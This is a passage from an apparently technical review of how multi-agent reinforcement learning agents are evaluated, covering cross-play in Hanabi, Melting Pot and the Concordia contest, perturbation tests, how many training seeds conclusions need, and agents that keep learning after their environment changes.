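| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

With familiar partners, the four methods score within 0.2 of each other, too close to distinguish them. With partners from other runs, their scores range from 2.5 to 22. In one bad SAD pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play the second.

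The last column shows how much a single training run can matter. Each agent takes part in 22 of the 132 pairings, and the averages imply that the worst SAD + other-play agent scored about half a point with the other eleven. That agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play did not prevent this because the convention stays the same however the colours are swapped.

### Whether other seeds can stand in for other partners

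Hu and colleagues describe play between runs as an easy substitute for play with people, because agents that can't coordinate with another run of their own method are unlikely to coordinate with a person. But success between runs doesn't imply success with people, as their own test shows. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. The self-play bot averaged 9.15 with people, after averaging 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their seeds. The other-play bot averaged 15.75 with people, while its method had averaged 22.07 between runs. Play between runs therefore ranked the two methods in the same order as play with people, but it showed a gap of about 1 point instead of more than 6, and it greatly overstated how well either bot would do with a person.

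The same ordering appears in the three-player game. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents score 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs and 12.18 with a program called Clone Bot. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) trains a bot of that name to reproduce moves from human games and uses it in place of human partners.

People are a severe test, but other-play was designed for a narrower case, in which separate teams agree on a training method and each write their own program for it. Researchers had almost always tested this case with agents from one program run with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether that is sufficient. They made 22 versions of other-play for a cooperative game called Yokai by changing details such as the network type, learning-rate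 schedule and weight initialization method, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with partners from the same version. The remaining agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions.

Wolski and colleagues conclude that other seeds are a reasonable substitute for other implementations. The result is encouraging, but if the two averages are treated as independent, which they aren't quite, the confidence intervals don't rule out a drop of about 0.3 points, or 7%. One team also wrote all 22 versions, and separate teams might disagree about things this team never thought to vary, such as which symmetries the game has. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only one game and one method.

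### Familiar places, unfamiliar company

Swapping partners between runs tests agents only with partners that learned in the same way. Melting Pot, a collection of tests from DeepMind, uses a wider range of partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) divides each test, called a scenario, into a substrate (the map, objects and rules) and a background population (the other agents in it). Most substrates have around eight players. The agents being tested, called the focal population, may train on the substrate as much as their developers like, but they first meet the background agents in the test and can't train further there.

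*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes two ways of mixing focal and background agents. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and a few background agents join them, while in visitor mode, focal agents are the minority. An agent that has trained only with agents like itself could do well as a resident, since most of its partners are familiar, but fail as a visitor to a group with different habits. A single average over both modes would hide this difference.

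Melting Pot changes an agent's partners but keeps the substrate the same, so a low score points to the partners as the cause, which it couldn't do if the map had changed too. Because the map stays the same, Melting Pot can't show whether an agent would cope with a new one.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) extended this design to language-model agents and added the dimension it lacked. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a contest held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The agents acted in simulated worlds described in text, where a "game master" program determined the results of their actions. Each agent was meant to cooperate skillfully in new substrates and with new co-players.

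There were five substrates:

- contestants on a reality show playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma
- friends trying to agree on a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders

In each environment, an agent could do well only by finding gains it shared with others. The organisers wrote the background players to resemble common human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and those who cooperate if others do. Resident mode with uncooperative newcomers tested whether the focal agents would keep cooperating with each other. Visitor mode with a cooperative majority tested whether a focal agent could recognise and adopt the local customs.

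Twenty-five teams entered. During development they could try their agents on public scenarios and see the scores. The organisers then ran the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with background players that the teams had not seen. The top five or six entrants (the paper gives both numbers) went on to a final round in which they also played with one another.

Every agent used the same frozen model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which nobody in the contest had trained. The teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or rearrange what the model read. The contest therefore tested whether the teams' designs carried over to new settings. It can't show how well a training procedure generalises, because there was no second procedure or training run to compare.

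The average agent scored 0.426, on a scale where 0 is a scenario's theoretical minimum and 1 is its maximum. Averages for single scenarios varied widely, and one was close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent", and most of the others did about as well or worse. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each substrate with the skills it seemed to need. Requiring any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered a scenario's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The same three agents ranked highest under Elo and several voting methods.

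Smith and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a large gap between current agents and reliable cooperation. However, the average of 0.426 doesn't by itself establish a *generalisation* gap, and a score of 1 may not be achievable, since some held-out scenarios included co-players who offered little chance to cooperate. Several teams reported much higher scores during development, which is better evidence of a failure to generalise. Smith and colleagues mention this as a sign of possible overfitting, which here would mean that people had tuned their code to the public scenarios.

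The new substrates also differed little from the old ones. The organisers made the held-out versions by changing the time, the place and the number of players in the same five dilemmas. Doing well on them would have shown that an agent could handle those dilemmas in new settings, but little about how it would handle a different kind of dilemma. The standard error of 0.005 on the average doesn't cover uncertainty about other kinds of dilemma, just as replaying a tournament can't show how a strategy would do against opponents who never entered.

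Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and its output was sometimes irrelevant to the task. The scores are weak evidence of what stronger models could do in the same scenarios.

### Cluttered kitchens and a replaced teammate

Agents trained from one starting state can lose most of their score when that state changes. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it. Training always began with every counter empty, but the test began with up to three objects already in the kitchen, such as a dish on a counter or onions in a pot. In a layout called Cross, self-play agents dropped from 399.5 points to 36.1 when the objects were chosen at random, and to 5.0 when an algorithm chose them to lower the score. Across the six layouts, random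 objects reduced these agents' scores by 74% to 96%.

LeRoy and Kolb (2025) report the opposite kind of result in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*. Two observers and two drones had to find and catch moving targets. Each agent learned separately while the others were also learning, and none trained with a deliberately varied set of teammates. In each test episode, the researchers replaced one of the four policies with one trained by a different algorithm. The average reward was 125.1 with the original team and 129.4 with the replacement.

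| | Wang and Liu | LeRoy and Kolb |
|---|---|---|
| What varied in training | Nothing in the starting state | Starting positions; teammates changed as they learned |
| What the test changed | Up to three objects in the kitchen | One policy out of four |
| Who controlled the team | One policy for both cooks | A separate policy for each agent |
| Agents tested | Five per algorithm | Not stated |
| Test games | 100 from each starting state | Not stated |

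The results don't conflict, because the cooks were tested only with familiar partners, and the drones only from the kinds of starting states they had trained on. The cooks had trained on the equivalent of a single CoinRun level, so the collapse in their performance is unsurprising. The cluttered kitchens were also workable, since agents that Wang and Liu retrained with varied starting states, using their own method, scored 279.4 in Cross with random objects. However, they don't say whether the test excluded the ten starting states used in retraining.

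Of the two, the kitchen result rests on firmer evidence. Rewards in the drone game vary enormously between episodes, with standard deviations of 142 and 154 for the two averages. If LeRoy and Kolb had run 100 episodes of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{141.62^2 + 153.70^2}{100}} \approx 21$$

points, and the data would be compatible with a loss of 37 points, nearly 30% of the reward. With 1,000 episodes they could rule out a loss of more than about 9 points. The paper doesn't give the number.

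Its other main claim has the same weakness. Agents trained with a rotating set of teammates averaged 174.5 with the replacement, 45 points more than the self-play agents. LeRoy and Kolb call the difference insignificant because the standard deviations are large and overlap. But standard deviations describe how much single episodes vary, while the uncertainty of an average shrinks with more episodes. About 106 episodes for each method would be enough to make a 45-point difference significant at the 5% level, at least for the particular agents tested. How far the difference would hold for newly trained agents depends on the number of training runs.

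Even if the drones did cope, the test was mild. Three of the four policies were familiar, which makes it a resident-mode test in Melting Pot's terms. The game may also leave little room for private conventions. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones see it automatically, so they don't have to agree on what a signal means, whereas Hanabi players do. Lanctot and colleagues had found almost no loss in two of their games, probably for a similar reason. Replacing one agent with a policy that acts at random would have been a useful control. If the reward had hardly changed, the test would have shown only that one teammate in four doesn't matter much.

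### Combinations, and partners that never respond

Testing an agent in new environments and with new partners separately can miss weaknesses that appear only when both change. Samvelyan trained agents for laser tag and car racing by choosing the level and the opponent together, and then tested them on levels and tracks designed by people. He also estimated a trained agent's regret, roughly how far it fell short of the best possible result, against each opponent on 16 random levels. The level and the opponent with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret. Testing new levels with familiar opponents, and then new opponents on familiar levels, would have missed that pair.

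Held-out partners also come from a pool that somebody chose, and their policies are often frozen too. Such partners can't learn over many matches to cooperate better with the agent or to exploit it. Some don't even respond within a match, which can make a poor method of coordinating look excellent. Suppose the lever game lasts many rounds, matching on any of the ten levers scores 1 point, and every held-out partner always pulls its own favourite lever. An agent that copies its partner's last choice will then score in every round after the first. It would pass a test with thousands of such partners. But if two of these agents start on different levers, they will swap levers every round and never score.

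## How many training runs a conclusion about a learning method needs

The tests in the last section scored particular agents, but the researchers mostly drew conclusions about methods, such as whether other-play produces agents that can work with strangers. Such conclusions have to allow for differences between agents trained from different random seeds, a source of error that tests of fixed strategies don't have.

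In *RE-0* (2026), researchers trained language models to control robots by writing code. On a task called spill, the model succeeded in 34 of 50 trials before training and in all 50 afterwards. Two more training runs with the same data and recipe produced models that each succeeded in 33. Testing the first model on another thousand trials would not have revealed this variation between training runs.

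### Runs and episodes

Suppose a researcher trains $K$ agents from different seeds and scores each on $M$ test episodes. Let $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviation between runs, meaning how much the agents' true average scores differ, and $\sigma_W$ the standard deviation within a run, meaning how much one agent's score varies from episode to episode. The standard error of the overall average is then given by

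$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{KM}.$$

This is the formula for a sample of opponents, with training runs in place of opponents. Playing more episodes per run therefore shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma_B = 10$ and $\sigma_W = 30$, the precision of an estimate from 5,000 test episodes depends almost entirely on how many agents play them.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
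|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 250 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.1 |

With five runs, even a million episodes each would leave the standard error at 4.5. A researcher who treated the 5,000 episodes as independent observations would report about 0.45, ten times too small. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise points out that testing a language model on 200 questions is not equivalent to training it with 200 independent seeds.

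Comparing two methods takes more runs still. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applied power analysis to this problem, a calculation of how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

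runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the runs' measured scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models by reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. A 5-point improvement then needs 16 seeds for each method, and a 2-point improvement needs 99. Picking the best of several close competitors is harder again. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that it can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm in each environment.

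The best way to divide a budget between training runs and tests depends on what is being measured. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of small network to find an object in a grid world, using 30 seeds for each, and retested each finished agent three times. Detecting a 5-point gap in final success would take 43 seeds with one test per agent and 36 with three, so extra tests helped little. They helped much more when the measure was whether or not a run had learned the task. Replaying the saved agents changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 runs of one network, and testing three times halved the seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference, from 93 to 46. Estimating the gap in final success to within 5 points would take 21 seeds if the conclusion covered only the 64 test maps, but 178 if it also covered new maps. In that case, adding test maps would help more than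 adding seeds.

Even a gap that appears in run after run can have an unexpected cause. The network with a memory did better than the one without on 29 of the 30 seeds, by 25 points on average. In a follow-up experiment, a network without a memory came within 3.3 points of the one with a memory when its input also included how far into the episode it was.

### Equal in training, different under a perturbation

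*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model, in which $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data can determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.3 a day, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ fits as well as $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$. But at the predicted peak, 23% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and 40% under the second. A program that fits the model to early data could return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

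D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Classifiers aren't agents, but training in the lever game from the last section is underspecified in the same way.

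The number of runs should therefore depend on the spread of scores under the perturbation, which can be much wider than the spread in training. Estimating the classifiers' average accuracy as precisely on pixelated images as on ordinary ones would take roughly 500 times as many classifiers.

Variation between training runs also helps to explain a failure. D'Amour and colleagues reason that if the training data reward the wrong rule, identically trained predictors should all fail in the same way. If some runs fail and others don't, the procedure can already produce the predictor the researcher wants, but nothing in training selects for it.

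### From five runs to interval estimates

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran the learning algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave $p = 0.0016$. This shows that seeds alone can produce such a gap, but not how often they do. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the most uneven split will look striking for almost any ten runs.

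Henderson and colleagues tried three published implementations of TRPO with the same network. Their average final scores on HalfCheetah were 1,939 (standard error 140), 834 (317) and 205 (256). Running more seeds of one implementation would not have revealed these differences, because it only gives a more precise estimate of that implementation's average. According to *How Many Random Seeds?*, all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

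Three to ten runs were still usual in 2021, when Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues re-examined the Atari 100k benchmark in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The benchmark tests how well an algorithm plays 26 video games after two to three hours of practice on each. The researchers ran each of five algorithms 100 times, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Published scores put an algorithm called OTR ahead of one called DER, but the 100 runs suggested that DER may be better. A precise estimate of the median score across games, the usual summary, required 50 to 100 runs.

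DER had also appeared to lose to CURL, whose paper used a scoring protocol that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. Researchers still report maximum scores. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) takes each run's highest success rate over 31 checkpoints, each tested on 128 household tasks, and averages it over three seeds. If an agent's true success rate were 80% at every checkpoint and the test results were independent, the highest of the 31 would average about 87%. The actual inflation is probably smaller because the checkpoints share the same tasks.

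For papers with few runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. After putting the games on a common scale, a researcher pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs of each, the researcher drops 65 scores at each end and averages the middle 130. One extremely high score can't raise this average as it would an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median from one set of runs to another.

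They calculate a confidence interval for this average with a stratified bootstrap:

- For each game, a program draws ten scores at random from the ten observed, putting each score back before drawing the next. Some scores appear more than once and others not at all.
- It calculates the interquartile mean of the new set of 260 scores.
- It repeats these steps thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

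"Stratified" means the program redraws each game's scores separately, so every game keeps its weight. When Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals against 200 runs of DER, those from ten runs were about right, but those from three were too narrow. The method only reuses observed scores, so it can't account for a kind of run that hasn't happened yet. In *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a set of simulated control tasks, for example, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 on two of eight tasks, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the next 17 had different ones.

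The interquartile mean also has a drawback for robustness tests because it ignores the worst quarter of the scores. If 4 out of 20 agents collapse on a single perturbed task, it drops all four scores, so the result is the same as if those agents had scored only slightly less than the others. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the proportion of runs above each score, which would show the collapse.

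"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also examined results on Procgen. It found that for a number of claimed improvements, one run of the new method had only a 50–70% chance of beating one run of the old method on a randomly chosen game. With a 60% chance, the new method may still be better on average, but someone who trains one agent with each method will often get a better agent from the old one.

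### Recent practice, and agents trained together

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of the papers and a proper analysis of variance between runs in 22. They recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Their count covers only this field and excludes multi-agent work.

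Some recent papers have adopted interval estimates. *XQCfD* (2026), for example, reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals over ten seeds. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) used eight seeds but calculated its intervals over test episodes, on the grounds that eight seeds were too few to estimate the variance between them. Intervals over episodes apply only to the agents tested and don't include the uncertainty about how an agent trained with another seed would perform.

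Four multi-agent papers from 2026 used few training runs, though four papers are too small a sample to represent the field. *TANDEM* trained one policy per method, tested it on 100 new episodes and limited its conclusions accordingly. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* used three runs, *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* used five, and *Coopetition-Gym v1* used seven.

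Training runs count as separate observations only if their randomness differs. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied considerably. The five identical runs show that the software is reproducible, but they count as one observation of the learning method.

Multi-agent work makes it easy to overcount in another way. Agents that train together shape one another's behaviour, so their scores aren't independent. Suppose five runs each train eight agents, and the scores of agents from the same run have a correlation of 0.5. The average over all 40 agents is then only as precise as an average over

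$$\frac{40}{1 + 7 \times 0.5} \approx 9$$

independent agents. If the correlation were 1, the 40 agents would count as five. Swapping partners between runs creates a similar problem. The 132 Hanabi pairings for each method in the last section came from only 12 agents, which is why leaving out one agent could raise an average by three points. A bootstrap for such results should redraw whole training runs, not pairings.

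### What one agent or one design can support

Thorough testing of one trained agent can support claims about that agent, such as that it fails when a sensor gives false readings. Such a failure also shows that the learning method can produce agents that fail, which refutes a claim that it always produces robust ones.

One successful training run can't show that the method usually produces robust agents. If $K$ independent runs all pass a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the proportion of runs that would fail is $1 - 0.05^{1/K}$. This limit is 95% after one run, 45% after five and 14% after 20. To bring it below 5%, a researcher needs 59 runs that all pass.

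A hand-written strategy has no variance between training runs, but it is only one person's design, and another person with the same instructions would probably have written a different program. If tit-for-tat withstands a perturbation, then people can write rules that withstand it, but other hand-written rules may still succeed where tit-for-tat fails. A claim about hand design in general would need programs from many people working independently on the same task, with designers replacing training runs in the variance formula.

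Axelrod's first tournament, with 14 programs by invited experts, came fairly close to an independent sample of hand-designed strategies. Strategy libraries are less suitable because they contain many variants of tit-for-tat, which are no more independent than agents that trained together. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning Axelrod's tournament, so using it to represent hand design is like training 14 agents and reporting only the best.

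## Agents that go on learning after the change

A continuing learner may score badly just after its environment changes and well later on, so a single score can't show how it copes. Let $u_0$ be an agent's payoff under the original conditions and $u_1$ its payoff under the altered ones. Let $\pi_0$ be the rules that all the agents follow before anyone responds to the change, and $\pi_1$ the rules they follow afterwards. The total change in payoff is then

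$$u_1(\pi_1)-u_0(\pi_0) = \left[u_1(\pi_0)-u_0(\pi_0)\right] + \left[u_1(\pi_1)-u_1(\pi_0)\right].$$

The first bracket is the immediate effect, with every rule held constant. Tests of fixed strategies and frozen policies measure only this effect. The second bracket is the effect of the agents' responses, which is zero for agents that can't respond.

### From no cooperation to 93%

The two effects can differ greatly, as Kejriwal and colleagues' change 20 ($R=6$, $S=15200$, $T=1110$, $P=1$) shows. Fixed strategies that ignore payoffs cooperate as often after this change as before it.

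Suppose agents seek their own payoff and play a single round with each partner. Under the ordinary payoffs ($T=10$, $R=6$, $P=1$, $S=0$), they all defect and earn 1 each. Just after the change they still defect and still earn 1, because $P$ is the same. The immediate effect is zero, so these agents would appear perfectly robust in a test that used frozen copies of them.

But anyone who switches to cooperation now earns 15,200 against a defector. The advantage shrinks as others switch too, since defecting still pays more against a cooperator. If a share $p$ of the population cooperates, the two moves pay equally when

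$$6p + 15200(1-p) = 1110p + 1(1-p),$$

which gives $15199 = 16303\,p$, or $p = 15199/16303 \approx 0.93$. Below that share cooperating pays more, and above it defecting does, so a large population of payoff-seekers should settle near 93% cooperation. Each agent then earns about 1,035 points a round, and the effect of responding is a gain of 1,034.

A single agent that learned while all the others stayed frozen would have gained 15,199 points. Retraining one agent against a frozen pool can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of learning when every agent learns. The group would do better if every agent tossed a coin instead of responding, for an average of about 4,079 points.

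The 93% cooperation rate also depends on which agents play each other. Two learners who always play each other could settle on another equilibrium with 50% cooperation, in which one always cooperates and earns 15,200 while the other always defects and earns 1,110.

### Lucas's argument about old rules and new policies

Economists call a similar warning the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, forecasters used past data to estimate equations for household spending and business investment, then used them to predict the effects of proposed policies. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that such equations describe decisions people made with certain expectations about the future, and that a new policy changes those expectations and therefore the decisions. He accepted that the equations gave good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence that they would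 hold under a different policy.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment. If firms expect the credit to be temporary, they have a reason to invest while it lasts. The standard method treated every credit as permanent and so missed this effect. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, introducing the credit would raise the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method estimated. He meant this ratio only as a rough indication of size, and expected it to be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

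The argument doesn't affect a test of a program that can't change, such as tit-for-tat, unless someone uses the test to predict what learners will do, or what programmers will do once they can rewrite their entries. It also applies to opponents, because a frozen agent's score against a frozen pool may not last once the pool can learn.

Lucas thought that people usually adapt slowly, so the immediate score is still a useful short-term forecast. But his examples assume that people understand the new policy and respond to it optimally. Learning programs often do neither, so we can't predict their new rules just from knowing that the rules will change.

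### Q-learners under twelve sets of incentives

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained new Q-learners for each version of the prisoner's dilemma they tested. They kept $T=50$, $P=25$ and $S=12$, and varied the reward $R$ for mutual cooperation and the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later. Each agent saw only the previous round's moves. The two agents in a pair played each other until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The researchers then froze both agents and recorded 1,000 more rounds. They ran 1,000 pairs for each of the 12 combinations of $R$ and discount factor. The table shows how often the agents cooperated, as a percentage.

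| Discount factor | $R=32$ | $R=40$ | $R=48$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 | 31 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 39 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 55 | 60 |

The Q-learners' cooperation rate rises steeply with $R$, whereas strategies that ignore payoffs would have the same rate across a row. Equilibrium theory alone would not have predicted these figures. Players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium in every cell except the top left one, yet the learners cooperated less than 3% of the time in four of the other eleven. People in laboratory experiments cooperated more than the baseline Q-learners in all 12 cells. With $R=40$ and a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time.

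The average in the last column fell from 66% to 60% because more pairs learned a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift after the discount factor rose to 0.95. Agents with this rule cooperate only after both players have defected, so two of them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

The results also depend on settings that are not part of the game. With $R=40$, an exploration schedule that gave each entry in an agent's table 50 times as many random trials on average halved cooperation to about 20% at a discount factor of 0.90, but raised it to about 85% at 0.95. Increasing the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.25 also cut the 39% cooperation rate to around 20%. When agents changed partners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% except at a discount factor of 0.95 with $R$ at 40 or 48.

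Training new agents under each set of payoffs shows what the method produces under those payoffs, but agents already in use might not learn the same behaviour. Suppose a pair has learned to defect constantly at $R=32$, and $R$ then rises to 48. Both agents still earn 25 a round, because $P$ hasn't changed. By the end of training they have practically stopped exploring, so neither would ever encounter the new reward. The defectors in the 93% example have the same problem, since they earn 1 before and after the change. If they made one move in ten at random, they would try cooperation about once every 20 rounds and soon discover the 15,200 points. With one random move in a thousand, they would try it about once every 2,000 rounds, and many tests would end before then.

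### Changing the environment during training

Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, changed the environment partway through training and let the agents keep learning. They used three games. In the first, taxis carry passengers around a grid. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river.

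Once the agents had reached a reasonable level, a program made random changes to their environment, such as new starting positions, extra walls, or apples and passengers in different places. It stopped when the new environment was a set distance $K$ from the old one. The distance is the sum, over all states of the game, of the differences in rewards and in what actions lead to. The researchers set $K$ to 50, 150 and 200. They defined resilience as the group's average reward after the change divided by its average reward before, and averaged the results over eight repeats.

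The study compared groups that could not communicate with groups using four communication methods. In the method shown below, agents learned to send symbols that would make events less surprising for the whole group.

| Game | Communication | Resilience, $K=50$ | $K=150$ | $K=200$ | Reward before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | None | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 3.56 |
| Cleanup | Learned symbols | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 11.41 |
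| Harvest | None | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 128.18 |
| Harvest | Learned symbols | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 186.50 |
| Taxis | None | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 141.35 |
| Taxis | Learned symbols | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 197.75 |

Across all four methods, groups that communicated were more resilient in 35 of 36 comparisons and equally resilient in the other. Keren and colleagues conclude that collaboration helps groups recover, but the evidence varies in strength. If the published standard deviations describe the eight repeats, the difference between the two Cleanup groups at $K=200$ is about six standard errors, while the corresponding difference for the taxis is less than one.

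Dividing by the earlier reward, rather than subtracting from it, can also change which group looks more robust. In Cleanup at $K=200$, the communicating group lost roughly 8.3 points and the silent group 3.3, so subtraction would make the communicating group look less robust. Yet it still ended up far ahead, with about 3.1 points to 0.2. As with the generalisation gap, a useless policy can score well on the ratio, so Keren and colleagues suggest considering it together with the reward.

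Their measure averages over a period after the change, so a communicating group could score higher either because it lost less at first or because it learned faster. Freezing a copy of each group at the moment of the change would separate these explanations. The frozen copy's score would show the immediate loss, and the gap between it and the group that kept learning would show how much that group gained by continuing to learn. A third copy, still training in the original environment, would show how much the group would have improved without the change.

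### Detection, first loss and recovery

The military research agency DARPA ran a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes its aim as developing AI systems that act appropriately in novel situations. Evaluators kept the details of the changes from the competing teams. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that the team behind a Monopoly-playing agent knew that rents or the positions of properties might change, but not which changes its agent would face.

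An agent in this programme had to notice a change as well as cope with it. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles, uses the programme's two standard measures of detection. The first is the percentage of trials in which the agent reports a change only after one has happened, so a false alarm lowers this percentage. The second is the number of altered tasks the agent needs before it reports the change, and the best possible score is 1.

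To measure performance, the Monopoly evaluators divided the agent's win rate after the change by a *baseline* agent's win rate before it. This ratio mixes skill with robustness. If the baseline won 30% of its games, an agent that drops from winning 60% to winning 45% scores 1.5, even though it now wins a quarter fewer games.

*NovelGym* (2024), a grid world for research on the same problem, measures the immediate loss, the time to adapt and the final success rate separately. Its agents must gather materials and craft a pogo stick. One kind follows a plan and starts learning only if a step fails. The other is a neural network that keeps training. Both succeeded every time before the change. The table shows averages over ten seeds for two of the changes, fencing in every tree and setting the crafting table on fire.

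| Change | Agent | Immediate loss in success rate | Steps to adapt | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Planner that can learn | 0.41 | 66,400 | 0.95 |
| Fence | Network | 1.00 | 701,760 | 0.92 |
| Fire | Planner that can learn | 1.00 | 252,000 | 0.95 |
| Fire | Network | 1.00 | 127,200 | 0.96 |

The network lost everything in both cases, but took more than five times as long to recover from the fence as from the fire. The size of the first loss is therefore a poor predictor of recovery time. *NovelGym* reports that the planners adapted faster under every change, but its figures for the fire contradict this.

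The final success rates are not very informative. An agent counted as adapted only once it had succeeded at least 90% of the time over five consecutive checks, so a low final rate was almost impossible.

Another change added a chest containing all the ingredients the agent needed. None of the planner's steps failed, so nothing triggered learning and it carried on as before. An agent that learns only from failure can recover from harmful changes and still miss helpful ones.

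### A fixed opponent that steers a learner

The ability to learn also gives opponents a way to influence an agent. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered what they called zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These are fixed rules that look only at the last round, yet force a straight-line relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, write the relationship as

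$$\pi_X - \kappa = \chi\,(\pi_Y - \kappa),$$

where $\pi_X$ is the fixed player's average payoff, $\pi_Y$ is the other player's, and the fixed player chooses $\kappa$ and $\chi$ within certain limits.

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fixed player can enforce $\kappa = 1$ and $\chi = 3$ by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating against a defector, 7/26 after defecting against a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. Its score per round then exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the fixed player gets 3.73.

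A learner that responds only to its own payoff will therefore move towards full cooperation, and each step will raise the fixed player's payoff three times as much as its own. The learner's payoff nearly doubles compared with constant defection, but its share of the points falls from 0.50 to 0.34. A test against a frozen defector would not show this, because the fixed player would earn 1 point a round throughout the match.

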